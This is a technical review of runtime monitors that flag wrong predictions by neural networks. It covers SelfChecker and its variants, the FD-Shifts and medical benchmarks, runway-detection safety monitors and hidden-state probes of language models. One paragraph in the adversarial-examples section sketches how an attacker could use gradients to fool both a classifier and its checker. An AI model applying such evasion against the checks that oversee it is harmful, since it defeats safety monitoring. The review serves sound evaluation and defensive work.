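F1 stayed high because most of these networks made many errors. The three CIFAR-10 networks, for example, classified only 63% to 70% of their validation images correctly, compared with test accuracies of 80% to 92% in the original study. This isn't an exact replication, since the networks and the division of the data were different, but it suggests that the original 2% false alarm rate depended on the networks that Xiao and colleagues chose.

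On MNIST, where all three networks were about 97% accurate, SelfChecker's results still differed greatly:

| MNIST network | Parameters | Errors caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 6,237 | 80% | 5.3% | 55% |
| 6 layers | 97,114 | 84% | 9.6% | 33% |
| 8 layers | 545,546 | 72% | 0.5% | 78% |

For the 6-layer network, only about one alarm in five was right. The 8-layer network gave results much like those of the original study. Guerriero and colleagues suggest that the two smaller networks don't provide SelfChecker with enough features. The layer search also used only 2,500 validation images, a quarter of the number in the original study. That could have led to poorly chosen layers, but it can't explain why the results differ between the three networks, because the number was the same for all of them.

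Guerriero and colleagues also trained the 8-layer network on data in which they had swapped the labels of two digits, such as 2 and 7. They call this label shift, although the term usually means a change in how often each class occurs. They conclude that SelfChecker isn't robust to such a change because it depends on the training set. If the training images labelled "7" are really 2s, the hidden layers will match a new 2 to those images and agree with the network's wrong answer.

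A second comparison uses tabular data instead of images. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) introduces DeepInfer, which works backwards through a network to derive conditions that a trustworthy input should meet. On data such as patient records and credit applications, the paper reports a recall of 59% and an F1 of 52% for SelfChecker, compared with 98% and 84% for DeepInfer.

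These figures aren't comparable with the ones above. The paper describes recall as the share of correct predictions that the checker accepts, so the 59% would mean that SelfChecker rejected about two fifths of the correct predictions, not that it caught 59% of the errors. That is a poor result, but DeepInfer's scores are also less impressive than they look, because a checker that accepted everything would have a recall of 100% and, for a classifier with 72% accuracy, an F1 of 84%. The paper also mentions that SelfChecker gave the same counts of right and wrong verdicts for several models on one dataset, so it may not have been working properly on this kind of data.

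Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate SelfChecker and DeepInfer in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*. They found it hard to reproduce the published results with the original code and data, and harder still to run either method on the other's datasets. The programs had hard-coded settings, such as which layers to consider for a given model, and calculated true and false positives differently. When Pinconschi and colleagues put both methods and a third, Prophecy, into a common framework, DeepInfer generally did best and SelfChecker appeared to use the most computing resources. They too left out softmax confidence, citing earlier work that had found it unreliable.

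### Deviating inputs

SelfChecker assumes that inputs resemble its training and validation data. In the first paper, Xiao and colleagues tested only slight random noise and gave no figures. They suggested that a separate detector could first screen out unfamiliar inputs, and SelfChecker would then check the predictions on the rest.

A more demanding test came with InputReflector, which detects deviating images and replaces them with similar training images. To evaluate it, Xiao and colleagues changed the blur, brightness, contrast or zoom of test images from MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10, then measured how well three methods could distinguish the changed images from the originals. All six researchers had also worked on SelfChecker, so they knew how to run it, but they also had an interest in showing that the new tool was better.

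InputReflector's detector is a network built on the classifier's own feature layers. It learns to place blurred images away from sharp ones, and very blurred images farther away still. At run time, its score is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image. The third method, Generalized ODIN, modifies the softmax output to make it better at revealing unfamiliar inputs. Averaged over three datasets and three networks, the AUROCs were:

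| Change | SelfChecker | Generalized ODIN | InputReflector's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 64% | 76% | 95% |
| Brightness | 63% | 75% | 91% |
| Contrast | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| Zoom | 55% | 71% | 88% |

For individual pairings of dataset and network, SelfChecker's average over the four changes ranged from 54.5% to 66.2%, where guessing gives 50%. InputReflector's detector ranged from 78.8% to 99.9%. It had trained on blurred images, which gave it an advantage on blur, but it also did well on the other three changes, which it hadn't seen. With thresholds chosen on validation data, the detector recognised 77.19% of the deviating images. The published version, *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022), reports 75.53%.

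To make the deviating images, the researchers searched for the strength of blur, brightness, contrast or zoom at which the classifier began to misclassify each image. As a result, the classifiers were wrong on nearly all the deviating images. Their average accuracy on familiar and deviating images together was 50%, which implies about 5% to 12% on the deviating ones if there were equal numbers of each. In these results, detecting a deviating image was therefore almost the same as detecting an error, which is what SelfChecker is designed to do.

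This set of images is harder than what a camera would normally produce, because the images were all close to the point where the classifier's prediction changes. A random sample of blurred photographs would include many that the classifier still got right and others far beyond the point of failure. The two leading classes have equal probabilities exactly where the prediction changes, so a plain softmax threshold might have done well, but the test didn't include one.

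The scoring also counted an alarm on a misclassified familiar image against SelfChecker, although such a warning would be correct. This could have lowered its scores on CIFAR-10, where the networks got 11% to 20% of the familiar images wrong. It can't explain the low scores on MNIST, where they got about 1% or less wrong.

The other problem concerns how AUROC applies to a checker that only answers yes or no. If $a$ is the share of deviating images that trigger an alarm and $b$ is the share of familiar images that do, then

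$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

An AUROC of 60% would mean that SelfChecker flagged deviating images only 20 percentage points more often than familiar ones. But some of the published scores don't fit its earlier behaviour. On zoomed digits, its AUROC with VGG-16 was 45%. By the formula, SelfChecker must then have flagged at least 10% of the familiar digits, but it flagged about 1% in the original tests. Either it raised many more false alarms this time, or the researchers calculated the AUROC from something other than the final alarm, such as the share of layers that agreed. SelfChecker separated the images poorly in either case, but the scores aren't enough to work out how many deviating images it missed.

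### A probable explanation

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor result to how far the deviating images are from the training data. SelfChecker's design suggests two more specific causes, but the experiments don't test either.

The first is that each layer picks the class with the highest density, however low that density is. Suppose a layer has one unit. Its activations follow a bell curve centred on 0 for training images of the digit 1 and a bell curve centred on 4 for training images of the digit 7, both with a standard deviation of 1. A familiar 1 with an activation of 0.5 has a density of 0.35 under the curve for 1 and 0.0009 under the curve for 7, so the layer infers a 1.

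Now suppose a brightened 7 gives an activation of −8. Neither class has training examples anywhere near that value. The density is about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ for "1" and $2 \times 10^{-32}$ for "7", so the layer again infers a 1. If the network also predicts a 1, the layer supports the wrong answer.

The ratio between the two densities at activation $x$ is $e^{8-4x}$, which is about 400 for the familiar digit and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ for the brightened one. As the activation moves away from all the training data, the densities favor one class more strongly, just as softmax confidence in a ReLU network rises with distance.

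The second probable cause is that layers share errors, because each works on the output of earlier ones. Blur or extra brightness changes the whole image before it reaches the first layer, so if the change makes a 7 look like a 1, most layers may infer a 1.

### Using low density as a warning sign

SelfChecker's test on self-driving cars avoids the first of these problems because it has no classes to compare, so it uses the density itself. Xiao and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the densities at each layer on the validation images. They set a cut-off at the 5% level and counted a layer against the prediction if the density fell below it. They labelled a case an anomaly if its steering error was above a similar cut-off.

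They tested two steering networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, on recordings released by SelfOracle's developers. The false alarm counts below follow from the published F1 scores:

| Network | Checker | Anomalies caught | Anomalies missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | SelfChecker | 201 | 2 | about 400 | 33% |
| DAVE-2 | SelfOracle | 156 | 47 | about 310 | 33% |
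| Chauffeur | SelfChecker | 114 | 8 | about 375 | 23% |
| Chauffeur | SelfOracle | 99 | 23 | about 395 | 20% |

SelfChecker missed very few anomalies, but most of its alarms were false. For DAVE-2, it caught 45 more anomalies than SelfOracle but raised about 90 more false alarms, so both had the same share of correct alarms. For Chauffeur, it did slightly better than SelfOracle on both measures but still raised three false alarms for every correct one.

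Low density alone was not enough for accurate alarms, at least for Chauffeur, where boosting removed most of the false ones. Xiao and colleagues ran the driving experiments only once because they used networks that SelfOracle's developers had already trained.

The results suggest that SelfChecker could work better for classifiers if it also raised an alarm when the highest density at most layers is unusually low, even if the layers agree with the prediction. The density of $5 \times 10^{-15}$ in the example above would trigger this alarm. This rule would also flag unusual images that the classifier labels correctly, and Xiao and colleagues didn't test it on blurred or brightened images.

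### Adversarial examples

For SelfChecker++, Xiao and colleagues tested the alarm on images that four attack methods had altered to cause errors. Two of these methods, FGSM and PGD, use the network's gradients to find small changes to the pixels that push it towards a wrong answer. FGSM does this in one step and PGD in many. The other two, ADAPT and RobOT, come from software testing and search for inputs that expose a network's weaknesses. The test used ConvNet for MNIST and FMNIST, and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. The shares of errors caught were:

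| Dataset | Checker | RobOT | ADAPT | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SelfChecker++ | 56% | 73% | 64% | 40% |
| MNIST | Dissector | 6% | 21% | 12% | 1% |
| FMNIST | SelfChecker++ | 77% | 85% | 72% | 67% |
| FMNIST | Dissector | 54% | 77% | 64% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | SelfChecker++ | 76% | 73% | 81% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dissector | 45% | 34% | 37% | 17% |

On average, SelfChecker++ caught 70.09% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4.05% of correct predictions. Dissector caught 35% and raised false alarms on 5.79%. The errors include ordinary mistakes on unaltered test images, which Xiao and colleagues counted as adversarial examples.

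Dissector's results depend heavily on its threshold. Xiao and colleagues point out that it can rank adversarial examples well and still miss most of them if the threshold is badly set. They chose the threshold using validation images, and one that works for ordinary errors may not suit attacks. The comparison is therefore fair for a user who has no examples of attacks, but it doesn't show how well Dissector could do with a better threshold.

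SelfChecker++ also raised more false alarms in this test than on familiar images, although the alarm is the same. For ConvNet on FMNIST, the rate was between 7.3% and 7.7%, compared with 0.51% on familiar images. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it was about 4%, compared with 0.64%. The paper doesn't explain the increase. One possibility is that the network classified some altered images correctly even though they disturbed its hidden layers.

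By the formula for a yes-or-no checker, the average rates correspond to an AUROC of 83%, well above the 61% that SelfChecker averaged on deviating images. The two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but one plausible reason for the gap is that an adversarial change is usually tiny at the input and grows as it passes through the network. Early layers may therefore still match the true class after the output has switched to a wrong one, and SelfChecker is designed to detect this disagreement. By contrast, a strong blur already changes the features at the first layer.

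All four attacks tried to deceive only the classifier, not the checker, so the claim that SelfChecker++ makes a network "immune to adversarial attacks" goes beyond the evidence. An attacker who knew the selected layers and had the recorded features could search for a change to an image that alters both the classifier's output and the inferred classes. SelfChecker's densities are sums of smooth bell curves, so gradients could guide that search just as they guide FGSM and PGD. The attacker wouldn't need to deceive every layer, since SelfChecker raises no provisional alarm if a majority of the selected layers agree with the wrong answer. The change would also have to pass the boosting check, which uses the same inferred classes.

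## Which confidence checks hold up across kinds of shift

In most large comparisons since 2022, a simple threshold on softmax confidence has been the most dependable way to catch wrong predictions. More elaborate scores beat it in some settings, mainly when inputs come from unknown classes, but none has consistently. The central study is FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues that tests confidence scores on familiar images and several kinds of unfamiliar ones.

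### How FD-Shifts compares the methods

The benchmark was a response to narrow testing. Separate communities work on misclassification detection, out-of-distribution detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation, all with the stated aim of stopping classifiers from failing silently. Most test only on familiar images, while out-of-distribution researchers test only on unknown classes and reward a detector for flagging unusual images rather than wrong answers. As a result, three similar methods had never appeared in the same comparison: ConfidNet, DeepGamblers (which trains the classifier with an option to abstain), and a method by DeVries and Taylor in which the classifier learns to output its own confidence.

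Jaeger and colleagues argue that tests of methods for catching a classifier's errors should count those errors. They use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as their measure. Their six training sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), iWildCam (wildlife photos from automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photos in broad categories) and CAMELYON (microscope images of tissue).

Besides familiar test images, the benchmark covers three kinds of shift. The first is corruption, such as blur or noise, which the researchers applied to the test images of the two CIFAR sets. The second, tested on four sets, is unseen subclasses, where the right label is available but the training data lack that variety of the class. For example, a classifier might learn "ape" from some species and then be shown another. The third is new classes, with images from classes left out of training or from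 another dataset, such as house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

The tests with new classes excluded the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, so the result reflects only how well a score separates correctly classified familiar images from images of unknown classes.

### Results with convolutional networks

The table gives AURC times 1,000 for convolutional networks, so 62.3 means an average error rate of 6.23%. The second column of scores averages the softmax probabilities over 50 dropout runs.

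| Test images | Softmax confidence | Softmax with dropout runs | ConfidNet | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 90.2 |
| iWildCam, unseen subclasses | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 87.8 |
| CAMELYON, familiar | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 10.1 |
| CAMELYON, unseen subclasses | 143 | 151 | 132 | 143 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 | 312 |
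| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 plus CIFAR-10 images | 312 | 311 | 321 | 318 |
| CIFAR-100 plus Tiny ImageNet images | 321 | 318 | 285 | 270 |
| SVHN plus CIFAR-100 images | 55.8 | 54.9 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

ConfidNet did worse than softmax confidence on iWildCam, where its AURC was more than twice as high. The two performed almost equally on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. ConfidNet did better on familiar CAMELYON images, with half the AURC of softmax confidence, and was better by a smaller margin on unseen subclasses.

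The CAMELYON results also show the risk of choosing a method by its performance on familiar images. DeepGamblers' own score did even better than ConfidNet on those images, at 4.08, but its AURC on unseen subclasses was 218, far worse than softmax confidence at 143. Results on this dataset varied so much that the researchers trained each network ten times instead of the usual five.

Softmax confidence remained useful on corrupted images. The CIFAR-10 classifier got 27.2% of them wrong, so ranking them at random would give an AURC of about 272, while ranking them by softmax confidence gave 93.0. The system still let through many more errors than on familiar images, where the AURC was 5.62, but much of that increase comes from the classifier making more mistakes.

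Jaeger and colleagues write that no method beats the softmax baseline, but they count the dropout version as part of that baseline. The dropout version did better than plain softmax confidence in nine of the ten rows above, though it needs 50 runs per image. Part of the gain comes from a more accurate classifier. On both CIFAR sets, ConfidNet was better than the dropout version at separating right from wrong answers, as measured by AUROC, but the dropout version had the lower AURC because training with dropout reduced the number of errors.

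The values for new classes need a different yardstick because many of the errors are unavoidable. If a share $e$ of all inputs gets a wrong answer, a perfect ranking has an AURC of

$$e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

With half the inputs from unknown classes, the lowest possible score is 0.153, or 153 on the table's scale. When Tiny ImageNet pictures are mixed with CIFAR-100, the largest logit lowers the score from 321 to 270, which is therefore a substantial part of the possible improvement. With house numbers instead, the largest logit did slightly worse than softmax confidence, scoring 544 against 533.

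### Results with a vision transformer

Jaeger and colleagues also tested a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet, and compared softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance:

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 plus CIFAR-10 images | 238 | 219 |
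| CIFAR-100 plus Tiny ImageNet images | 255 | 222 |
| iWildCam plus held-out classes | 267 | 360 |

Mahalanobis distance was better at spotting pictures from other datasets and worse at nearly everything else. Capelli and colleagues found the same pattern. Jaeger and colleagues write that the advantage disappears when the new classes come from similar pictures, but their results are mixed. Mahalanobis distance did better when they added CIFAR-10 images to CIFAR-100, a pairing they count as similar, and much worse on iWildCam.

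With this network, averaging dropout runs was much riskier than using plain softmax confidence. Its AURC was 304 compared with 62.5 on unseen subclasses of CAMELYON, and 18.2 compared with 9.77 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The two classifiers were trained separately, so the dropout version may have been less accurate as well as worse at ranking its answers.

### How much rounding matters

The vision transformer's scores depend heavily on numerical precision, because rounding to exactly 1 leaves many of its predictions tied. On BREEDS, Jaeger and colleagues measured this effect on softmax confidence:

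| Arithmetic | Predictions with a rounding error | AUROC for errors | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 80.2% | 72.65% | 11.43 |
| 32-bit | 52.6% | 88.88% | 4.56 |
| 64-bit | 0.4% | 94.35% | 1.89 |

The classifier and its answers are the same in every row, and only the precision of the confidence scores changes. Moving from the usual 32 bits to 64 adds 5.5 points of AUROC. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 9 points, from 85.85% to 94.90%.

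Rounding can reverse the result of a comparison. With familiar CIFAR-10 images, softmax confidence had an AURC of 3.48 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.95 in 64-bit. Mahalanobis distance scored 1.48, so it would have looked better than softmax confidence at the default 32-bit precision. Earlier comparisons that used vision transformers without correcting for rounding may have underrated softmax confidence.

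How much rounding affects AUROC depends on which predictions end up tied. On iWildCam, rounding affected 15% of the vision transformer's predictions but changed AUROC by only 0.03 points. For convolutional networks, 32-bit precision was nearly always enough. The largest AUROC loss was 0.06 points.

### Medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reached much the same conclusion with different data and a different measure. They compared nine confidence scores, including ConfidNet, the trust score, dropout sampling and ensembles of three networks, and none consistently beat softmax confidence. The six datasets covered colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. Repeating the tests with two other network designs, for the methods that need less computation,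 gave the same result.

The trust score did well on some datasets but much worse than the other checks on kidney cells and chest X-rays. Plots of the features showed that the classes overlapped more in those two datasets. The trust score is based on distances between classes, so it works poorly when the network does not keep them apart.

Softmax confidence was also far from perfect. AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, but when set to falsely reject 20% of correct predictions, the checkers still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. The breast ultrasound results are less certain than the rest because that dataset has only 780 images. A fifth of them are used for testing, which at 74% accuracy leaves about 40 errors to detect.

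Bernhardt and colleagues avoided measures like AURC, which FD-Shifts uses, because higher accuracy lowers AURC by itself. Ensembles, for example, raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells. They therefore used AUROC and trained all the networks with the same amount of dropout. AURC makes more sense for choosing between complete systems, and AUROC for choosing a score for a classifier that won't change. Softmax confidence was hard to beat on both measures, so its good results in FD-Shifts don't seem to be due to the use of AURC.

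The medical benchmark covers familiar images, except for the colon tissue, whose training and test images came from different clinical centres. A 2023 study by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger added corruptions, images from other sources and unseen forms of disease. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports that this study also found no method that consistently beat softmax confidence, although averaging dropout runs did best overall.

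The same paper describes OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark with 14 medical datasets and 24 methods. On it, scores based on layer features mostly did better than scores based on probabilities. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because OpenMIBOOD measures how well methods detect unusual images rather than wrong diagnoses.

### A broader comparison from 2025

*A Systematic Analysis*, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier released in November 2025, uses the FD-Shifts procedure and adds many newer scores. It covers a VGG-13 network trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer, each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. The researchers judged how unfamiliar another dataset was by its distance from the training images in the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

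They report AURC and a variant called *AUGRC*. At each threshold, AUGRC divides the number of accepted wrong predictions by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. For five predictions in the order right, right, wrong, right, wrong, the shares are 0, 0, 20%, 20% and 40%, which average to 16%, compared with an AURC of about 20%. AUGRC gives less weight to an isolated error at the top of the ranking. If the most confident of 10,000 predictions is wrong, the error rate among accepted predictions starts at 100%, but the share used for AUGRC starts at 0.01%.

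Small differences between scores can be due to chance, so the researchers ranked the methods in each setting and looked for groups that were statistically tied for first place. These are the methods they single out:

| Test images | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Softmax confidence and an entropy score | Softmax confidence and several entropy scores |
| Unknown classes, similar pictures | Largest logit, a related score called energy, and a nearest-neighbour score | A gradient score and a feature-reconstruction score |
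| Unknown classes, very different pictures | Distances to class averages, class boundaries or near neighbours | A gradient score and a feature-reconstruction score |

The later study's result for familiar images supports FD-Shifts. For unknown classes, it finds a greater advantage for specialised scores, even when the new pictures resemble the training data. Some of this disagreement comes from how the two studies sort their datasets. FD-Shifts treats Tiny ImageNet as a wholly different dataset from CIFAR-10, but by CLIP distance it is one of the closest. An advantage on Tiny ImageNet therefore counts as success on a distant dataset in FD-Shifts, but on a similar one in the later study. The later study also includes scores that FD-Shifts didn't test.

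Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between the networks to how their features are arranged. In the VGG-13 network for Tiny ImageNet, images of a class lie close to the class average, so distance from that average is informative. The vision transformer keeps more of the structure from its earlier training, and its classes form less regular clusters. This explanation fits the medical benchmark, where the classes overlap and the trust score did badly.

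The studies also differ on dropout. In FD-Shifts, dropout runs lowered the AURC of softmax confidence on familiar CIFAR-10 images from 5.62 to 5.23. In the later study, the best AUGRC on those images was 3.91 without dropout runs and 4.54 with them. Dropout did help on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes (200), lowering the best score from 97.1 to 91.4. The studies probably differ partly because FD-Shifts compared the same score with and without dropout, while the later figures compare the best of many scores and training methods in each group.

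Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't test blurred, brightened or otherwise corrupted images. Their results therefore leave the FD-Shifts findings on corruption as they were.

### Safety monitors in 2025 and 2026

Engineers who build monitors for cars and aircraft have also moved towards judging them by the wrong predictions they catch rather than the unusual inputs they spot. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) argue for this standard in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They add that a monitor may work well against one threat and badly against another, so developers should test monitors against every threat that a safety analysis identifies.

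Dario and colleagues followed this approach in their runway-detection experiment. One monitor measured four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It raised an alarm if any of them was extreme compared with the training images. The second was a range monitor on the network's last layer before the output, with ranges recorded from correct detections. The published results are shares of all images, from which these rates follow:

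| Test images | Images with an error | Image statistics: errors caught | Image statistics: false alarms | Network monitor: errors caught | Network monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Strong brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Strong defocus blur | 62% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

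On the original images, the network monitor was useful but missed four fifths of the errors. With strong blur or noise, it became worse than random, flagging a larger share of the correct detections than of the wrong ones. Softmax confidence did not fail this badly on corrupted images in FD-Shifts, although the task and type of monitor are different.

The monitor based on image statistics seems to solve the problem only by rejecting every image with strong brightness, blur or noise. That may be right for a landing aircraft if a pilot can take over, but it doesn't identify which detections are wrong. On the original images, 21% of the monitor's alarms were right, which is hardly better than chance because 20% of all images contained an error. Dario and colleagues suggest using this monitor to screen out damaged images and the network monitor to check the rest. They didn't test a monitor based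 on the network's confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether either monitor improves on that.

SPROUT, the monitor by Khokhar and colleagues, combines softmax confidence with entropy, an autoencoder's error, and agreement with other networks. They tested it on six network designs and four image datasets, training its decision rule on three datasets and testing it on the fourth, so the rule had to work on a new task. For AlexNet on food photographs, SPROUT cut accepted wrong answers from 16.7% to 3.3% of inputs. It caught nearly all errors on CIFAR-10 but few on pictures of flowers and facial expressions.

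Agreement with the other five networks had the most influence on SPROUT's decisions, with a weight of 48%, followed by softmax confidence at 18% and entropy at 15%. FD-Shifts didn't include ensembles, so this doesn't contradict its results. The weights suggest that agreement with other networks can provide information beyond softmax confidence, although the medical benchmark found no consistent benefit from small ensembles. SPROUT takes about five times as long as the classifier alone. Khokhar and colleagues compare SPROUT with no monitor rather than with a softmax threshold, and they don't report separate results for corrupted images or unknown classes.

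### Hidden states in language models

Researchers have also looked for signs of error in the hidden layers of large language models. They often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer is right. As with image classifiers, the important comparison is between the probe's predictions and the probabilities the model already outputs.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of this in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, using 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters and four multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, they used 50 labelled questions and averaged the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers separately. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it. This simple method did as well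 as a trained probe.

On three general-knowledge benchmarks, it scored 3.4 to 26.0 points below the best method based on answer-letter probabilities, across all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Using 200 labelled questions didn't close the gap.

The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On this dataset, the hidden states did better than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But most of this advantage remained when the researchers derived the direction from the answers alone. So the hidden states seem to reflect whether a statement is true in general more than whether the model has answered a particular question correctly. For Qwen2.5-14B, one of the largest models in the test, the advantage disappeared.

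The directions carried over between the three knowledge benchmarks but were almost unrelated to the TruthfulQA direction. Other work also finds transfer between similar tasks. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using the model's hidden state before it began to answer. The probes predicted success on other knowledge datasets better than the models' stated confidence did. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports good transfer between two sets of mathematics problems, but unstable results from logic to mathematics.

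Probes can thus look strong or weak depending on what they are compared with. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) first combined everything available outside the hidden layers, including the question, the answer text, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, then measured how much adding the hidden state raised AUROC. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the gains were 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points when the models had to produce cybersecurity identifiers, and 2.9 and 6.0 points on multiple-choice questions. By itself, the hidden state was a better predictor on the identifier task than on the multiple-choice questions, but the other information was already close to perfect on the identifier task, which left little room for improvement.

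*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect small gains. Correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent, whereas a model's decision to refuse a question must leave a trace in its hidden state. In the paper's tests, hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise.

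### What can be inferred about SelfChecker

None of these comparisons includes SelfChecker, so they don't show whether it is better or worse than softmax confidence. The poor results of ConfidNet and Mahalanobis distance on some datasets also don't apply directly to SelfChecker, because the versions tested in FD-Shifts use the network's final features, whereas SelfChecker checks for disagreement among many layers.

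The most favourable indirect evidence for SelfChecker comes from CIFAR-100, where it caught 84% of a VGG-16 network's errors and raised false alarms on 6.6% of correct predictions. Capelli and colleagues tested softmax confidence on their own VGG-16 network for the same dataset, and it caught only 35% of the errors at a false alarm rate of 5%. SelfChecker's slightly higher false alarm rate is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the two networks may differ in ways that affect the result, and SelfChecker raised far more false alarms in outside tests by Guerriero and colleagues.

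SelfChecker also had a higher F1 score than ConfidNet in all ten of its original tests, and in FD-Shifts ConfidNet did about as well as softmax confidence on familiar CIFAR images. SelfChecker would therefore plausibly do well on such datasets. These results give little evidence of how it would do on harder ones like iWildCam, where ConfidNet did much worse than softmax confidence and nobody has published results for SelfChecker.

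There is less reason to expect SelfChecker to work well on unknown classes, because it ignores how far an image is from the training data, which Mahalanobis distance and similar scores rely on. On blurred and brightened images, SelfChecker did only slightly better than guessing, while softmax confidence in FD-Shifts remained far better than a random ranking. But the images in SelfChecker's test were chosen differently and may have been harder for any method.

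On CIFAR-100, SelfChecker accepted 6,764 of the VGG-16 network's 10,000 predictions, and 524 of the accepted predictions were wrong. Anyone with the original network could easily compare SelfChecker with softmax confidence by accepting the 6,764 predictions with the highest softmax confidence and counting the errors.

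## How an alternative prediction is produced

After raising an alarm that a prediction is probably wrong, SelfChecker, SelfChecker++ and InputReflector each offer an alternative, which Xiao and colleagues call *advice*. SelfChecker takes a vote among the network's hidden layers. SelfChecker++ has the network classify a generated image that resembles the original, and InputReflector returns the label of a similar training image. In the published tests, the advice automatically replaces the network's answer, so it improves accuracy only if it is right more often than the answers it replaces.

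### A weighted vote among hidden layers

SelfChecker's advice starts from the same inferred classes as its alarm. It weights the layers' votes by how often the network confused each pair of classes in validation, because some mistakes are much more common than others. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a 1, which a network may easily label as a 7 but rarely as a 2. A simple majority would be enough for the handwritten 6 that a network mistook for a 1, since two of the three layers infer a 6.

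For each predicted class $p$, SelfChecker collects the validation images that the network labelled $p$ and that triggered a provisional alarm. It groups them by true class $t$ and searches for the set of layers whose majority most often infers $t$ for that group. With $a_{p,t}$ for the accuracy of the best set, the weight is

$$W_{p,t} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n_{p,t}\, a_{p,t}}{N_p} & \text{if } t = p \\[2ex] \dfrac{n_{p,t}\, a_{p,t}}{N_p - F_p} & \text{if } t \neq p \end{cases}$$

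where $n_{p,t}$ is the number of images in the group, $N_p$ the number of provisional alarms for the predicted class, and $F_p$ the number of those alarms that were false. SelfChecker builds a second set of weights from the images that triggered no provisional alarm, for use when boosting adds one.

For a new image, the score of each class is its weight times the share of its selected layers that infer it. Suppose 50 validation images labelled "1" triggered provisional alarms, and 20 of them really were 1s, 18 were 7s, 9 were 6s and 3 were other digits. If every accuracy is 80%, the weights are 0.32 for "1", 0.48 for "7" and 0.24 for "6". A new 6 that the network labels "1" might then get these scores:

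| Class | Weight | Layers that infer it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1 of 3 | 0.107 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1 of 4 | 0.120 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 3 of 4 | 0.180 |

The advice is "6", which is correct. But if two of the four layers used for "7" had inferred a 7, the score for "7" would be 0.24 and the advice would be "7", even though the layers support "6" more strongly.

If the classifier never mistook one class for another in validation, that confusion has a weight of zero, and SelfChecker can't recommend the first class in place of the second, however many layers infer it. There are 90 possible confusions among ten classes and 9,900 among 100. ResNet-20 misclassified 3,048 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100. If it made about as many errors on the 10,000 validation images, at least two thirds of the possible confusions had a weight of zero.

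### Why the vote adds so little accuracy

Xiao and colleagues report that the advice raised accuracy by an average of 0.138 percentage points for networks with 10 classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points for networks with 100. The changes are small because every final alarm replaces the network's answer with a different class. A false alarm therefore always turns a right answer into a wrong one. A correct alarm repairs the error only if the advice names the true class, and otherwise it swaps one wrong answer for another. The change in the number of right answers is

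$$\text{change} = \text{repairs} - \text{false alarms}$$

SelfChecker flagged 467 of ResNet-20's predictions on FMNIST, of which 376 were wrong and 91 were right. Replacing them raised accuracy from 92.74% to 92.80%, or about 6 images in 10,000. Since the replacements made the 91 right predictions wrong, they must have corrected about 97 of the 376 errors, or 26%.

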